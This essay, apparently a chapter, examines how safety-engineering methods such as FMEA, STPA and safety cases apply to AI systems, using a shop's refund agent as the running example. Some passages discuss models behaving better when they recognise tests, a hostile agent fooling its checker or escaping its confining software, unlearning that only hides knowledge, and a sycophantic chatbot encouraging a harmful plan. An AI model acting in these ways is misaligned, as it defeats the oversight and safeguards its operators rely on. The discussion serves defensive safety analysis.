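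A declared domain also includes only the conditions that people think of. *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?* (Ryan and McDermid, 2024) notes that such descriptions depend on human understanding of variations and expected limitations. An engineer describing a camera's domain knows to include snow, but with Codex, one word in the request often determined whether the code was correct, and nobody could have known in advance which words to list.

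This approach mostly works for the electronics shop, which can state that its agent handles refund requests for the shop's own orders and use ordinary software to reject everything else. The approach works much less well for a chat assistant, whose users decide what it is for from one message to the next.

It also leaves open who is responsible for hazards that all deployments share. Suppose 50,000 companies use a model that too readily treats forged documents as genuine. If each loses money this way once every ten years, each may reasonably accept the risk. But together they have 5,000 losses a year, and a criminal with one good forgery can try it on all of them in the same week.

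The developer is best placed to correct this weakness. A failure mode in the developer's analysis is a cause in the customer's, as with NASA's fuel valve, so the developer could publish a list of known failure modes for customers to copy into their own analyses.

Making developers do this is harder. Trail of Bits' *NTIA Comments*, a submission to a US government agency, argues that without legal standards, accountability practices have an effect only where developers have already specified claims. A developer that has never claimed its model resists forgeries can't breach that claim. The EU's code gives developers duties, but only for large-scale risks, so it can leave no one responsible for a small loss repeated at thousands of companies.

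### Readable neurons and missing parts

In 2022 a researcher told Rismani and colleagues that a large model's functions have no clear boundaries. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, may now be able to draw some. The smallest parts they could draw boundaries around are neurons, which each compute one number from the numbers they receive.

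In 2023 a project that Nick Cammarata had started at OpenAI could interpret about 1.7% of a model's neurons, even by its most generous measure. Many researchers believed that networks pack unrelated concepts into the same neuron. In October 2026 Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that they had misread the evidence. When positive and negative outputs are counted separately, roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. Some jobs only look unrelated. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself".

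Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis based on preliminary audits, and the percentages depend on what counts as one job. Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic found independent support in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* by examining what neurons contribute to a model's output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

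One example is a neuron that pushes a small Llama model towards the word "John", both when the question is about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's function is easy to identify, but an analyst still couldn't write down its failure mode, because adding "John" is right for some questions and wrong for others, and nobody has specified when this neuron should do it.

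The shop's agent might have a neuron that responds to couriers' reports and makes the agent more likely to approve the refund. If a forged report activates it, the shop loses €2,000 even though the neuron has worked exactly as it does for a genuine report.

Many functions also belong to groups of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced the matching of a verb to its subject to about 100 neurons. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, counted the neurons a model needs for each token (a word or part of a word) to keep its predictions almost unchanged. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needs about 14,000, and the largest about 286,000. The team that analyzed the Radiation Planning Assistant identified one failure mode about every six minutes. At that pace, writing one entry for each of the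 286,000 neurons needed for a single token would take more than three years of round-the-clock meetings.

Software can write the descriptions much faster. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) used AI agents to describe neurons in another Qwen model. Given these descriptions, a second model could distinguish passages that activate a neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. A hazard analyst would care more about unusual inputs. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) recommends tests on malicious prompts, gibberish and patterns the model must learn from the prompt.

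A plausible description can also be wrong. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that several common methods can produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. Tigges and colleagues compared the neurons they studied with random directions in the network, which guards against part of this problem.

Interpretability is already useful for checking safeguards. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examined models that developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the unlearning methods tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it. An analyst who had listed "the model has forgotten this" as a control would need to change that entry. Neurons also helped auditors find hidden behaviour in models after further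 training. In both uses, researchers already had a specific question. An FMEA needs a list of parts and requirements before anyone knows which question to ask, and neurons don't yet provide that list.

Khlaaf considers FMEA and fault trees unsuitable for AI systems because these methods assume that parts fail at random, whereas a model's failures are systematic. This is a good objection to using FMEA on a network's internal components, but it is too broad, since FMEA helped the radiotherapy teams with human errors.

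### Actions and the tools that limit them

Analysts may be able to list a model's actions even if they can't list its parts. Automated methods of hazard analysis typically take a fixed list of a robot's functions, such as "navigate" and "lift", and look up the risks of each. *ARGOS* (2026) argues that this fails for robots that follow open-ended instructions, because each instruction can create a new situation. For example, lifting a pan may be harmless, but carrying one full of hot oil past a toddler is dangerous.

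The usual remedy is to restrict actions at the point where the model calls its tools, as in the rules for the calendar agent. The shop's agent may approve a refund for any number of reasons, but every refund goes through a single command, which can be checked. This is probably the most successful of the six replies, because nobody has to predict the model's reasoning.

Restrictions can also cover sequences of actions that nobody has reviewed. An agent with 20 commands can issue five commands in 20⁵ = 3.2 million different sequences. A rule that no order may receive two refunds applies to all of them, as long as every payment goes through the program that enforces the rule.

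This breaks down if one of the 20 commands is "run any program". The list is still short, but you can no longer tell much from it about what the agent can do. With a chatbot, the only command may be to send text, and the danger lies in the content of that text. The sycophantic version of GPT-4o encouraged a harmful plan without using any tools. Ordinary code can't reliably recognize such encouragement, so the check would probably be another language model, which may make the same mistakes.

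Restrictions also make an agent less useful. Companies buy general-purpose agents partly for tasks that nobody listed beforehand, and an agent limited to approved actions will sometimes be unable to do what its owner wants.

### Models that change after the analysis

A company may not know that its system has changed. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, point out that many products depend on models that another company maintains and can update without notice. The owner of such a product can't freeze the version that the analysts studied. When Tetteh and colleagues applied STPA to their own tool, one hazard was that two parts of an analysis could come from different model versions without anyone noticing.

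Leveson writes that accidents usually follow some kind of change, and that there may be warnings beforehand. The new catalyst at Moerdijk had already led to similar incidents at other Shell sites, where special conditions prevented an explosion.

A team could repeat the analysis whenever the model changes. The second FMEA of the Radiation Planning Assistant took at least 180 hours of staff time, so repeating it for monthly updates would take at least 2,160 hours a year, more than a full-time job. Rismani's STPA of the image tools took 30 to 36 hours for all three boundaries, so repeating it monthly would take about 400 hours a year.

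AI could reduce the work. Siddique reports that some firms claim it cuts the effort of safety certification by 60% to 80%. If the same saving applied to the FMEA, the annual total would fall to between 432 and 864 hours. Siddique also cites an experiment in which 64% of a language model's answers in a hazard analysis contained useful information, though someone would still have to identify the 36% that did not.

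Leveson proposes a routine that takes less work. Analysts write down the assumptions that the design's safety depends on, and staff watch for signs that one of them no longer holds. At Moerdijk, staff would have checked whether the catalyst still had its original composition. At the shop, one assumption might be that the checker catches 95% of the agent's wrong approvals. Staff would measure that rate again after an update and reopen the analysis if it had fallen.

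This seems a good compromise between a full analysis and none for routine updates. It works less well when a new model gains an ability, because the old analysis may contain no assumption about something the old model could never do. The Codex table did record the limit behind its 1E rating, but once that limit was gone, analysts would still have had to work out which other hazards the new ability created.

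### A component that responds to the analysis

A language model can recognize some tests and may behave better during them, which a pump undergoing failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) cannot do. Ratings and probabilities taken from those tests may therefore be too favourable.

Security engineers are used to opponents who study the defences, but their methods don't transfer directly. Khlaaf explains that safety engineers protect the surroundings from the system, while security engineers protect the system from hostile surroundings. Here, the possible opponent is a component of the system itself. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the two fields have traditionally made separate cases, despite efforts to combine them. STPA makes them easier to combine because, as Leveson points out, it treats intentional and unintentional causes of a loss alike.

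An analyst who borrows from security would assume that the model misbehaves whenever its permissions allow, instead of estimating how often it does. In the shop's fault tree, the probability that the agent wrongly approves a large refund would rise from 1% to 100%. If the checker still missed 5% of the wrong approvals, about 5% of large requests would end in a wrong payment. But an agent working against the shop would choose whatever fools the checker, so the checker's miss rate could approach 100% too. The AND gate would then offer almost no protection. The payment program's block on double refunds would still work, as long as the agent could not change the program.

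This reply requires analysts to count only the safeguards that would hold against a hostile model. A refund agent can be useful under that rule, but an agent that writes much of a company's software, possibly including its safeguards, might have hardly any that count.

In security engineering, red teaming means staging an attack to test whether an organization detects it and responds. Khlaaf observes that AI developers use the term for probing a model for harmful output. A security-style exercise would show the shop whether its supervisor notices a misbehaving agent and pauses it in time, regardless of how the agent behaves in tests.

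### Disagreement about losses

Radiotherapy staff may disagree about how serious an error is, but they all want the patient to receive the right dose. A general-purpose model affects people who want different things, and its developer has to consider losses that are much harder to define.

The Codex analysis defines direct harm to include emotional injury, damage to property and the erosion of democratic structures, and its severity scale puts direct harm in the same category as death. Taken literally, the scale rates an abusive message that upsets one reader as severely as a fatal accident. Khlaaf and colleagues presumably didn't intend this, but another team using the scale would have to guess where emotional harm belongs.

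STPA avoids part of the problem because its list of losses can include those that matter to different groups, and nobody has to rank them. Khlaaf adds that a developer can't settle the question by building a system that behaves as intended, because the intended behaviour may itself harm others. The people affected therefore need a say in what goes on the list, as participants had in the study of the Dutch welfare tool.

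The disagreement returns when two constraints conflict. Suppose someone asks a chatbot for the highest safe dose of a painkiller. Answering could help a person who wants to overdose, but refusing might leave a parent with a sick child to guess. The chatbot can't tell who is asking, so either response can create a hazard. Designers may find a third option, as when passengers on a burning train can escape into the next carriage. Otherwise, someone has to decide which hazard to accept.

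Analysts sometimes avoid such decisions by comparing a system with whatever it replaces. Lee and colleagues describe arguments that a system is acceptable if it is "no worse than baseline", and note that the existing system often has no formal certification. The comparison could work for the shop if its clerks used to decide refunds and it knows their error rate. It would not help with a use that has no predecessor, or if the new system moved the losses from the company to its customers.

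### Whether new science has to come first

Supporters of system-level analysis don't think analysts need to understand how a model works internally before they begin. Leveson recommends using STPA before a detailed design exists, so that engineers can derive requirements for components that nobody has built yet.

Feakins and colleagues also consider established methods appropriate for advanced AI. One such method is the safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The UK's nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965. AI developers have adopted the idea, but Feakins and colleagues complain that developers' arguments mostly begin once a model is finished and depend on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. They write that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not because test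 planes don't crash. An AI developer could likewise change training to limit a model's knowledge of chemical or biological weapons, or consider, before building a new type of model, whether people will be able to follow its reasoning.

Lee and colleagues take nearly the opposite view, that the logic of traditional safety arguments is insufficient by itself. Those arguments rely on detailed specifications and known hazards, but developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training, and some unexpected behaviour appears only in tests that resemble real use. They accept that safety engineers already deal with probabilities, human operators and gradual change, but they still propose new templates for safety arguments, which developers would keep updating as they discover more.

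Khlaaf agrees with parts of both positions. The design of a machine-learning model determines how it learns but not what it learns, so many techniques that give engineers confidence in ordinary software don't work for these models. Khlaaf still recommends system-level methods, including STPA.

Safety engineers and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "knowing" a component. An engineer may not need to know how a pump works inside, but does need to know the highest pressure it can produce. The equivalent for a model is an upper limit on its abilities, which tests are poor at establishing. Solving a task shows that a model can do it, but a model that fails might succeed with a better prompt or further training.

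The shop can manage without this knowledge because its payment program, which is outside the model, limits the damage the model can do. The case for new science is much stronger when the model might get around that limit, for example by finding a flaw in the software that confines it. Even then, some of the work can start immediately. Carlucci and colleagues found no named person with the power to pause a model already in use. A company can appoint one without any theory of neural networks, though that person would still need to know when to pause the model.

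Developers could find out how far they are from having such a theory by writing down, before each training run, what they expect the new model to be unable to do, and later counting how many of those predictions were wrong. The Codex team implicitly made a prediction of this kind with its 1E rating.
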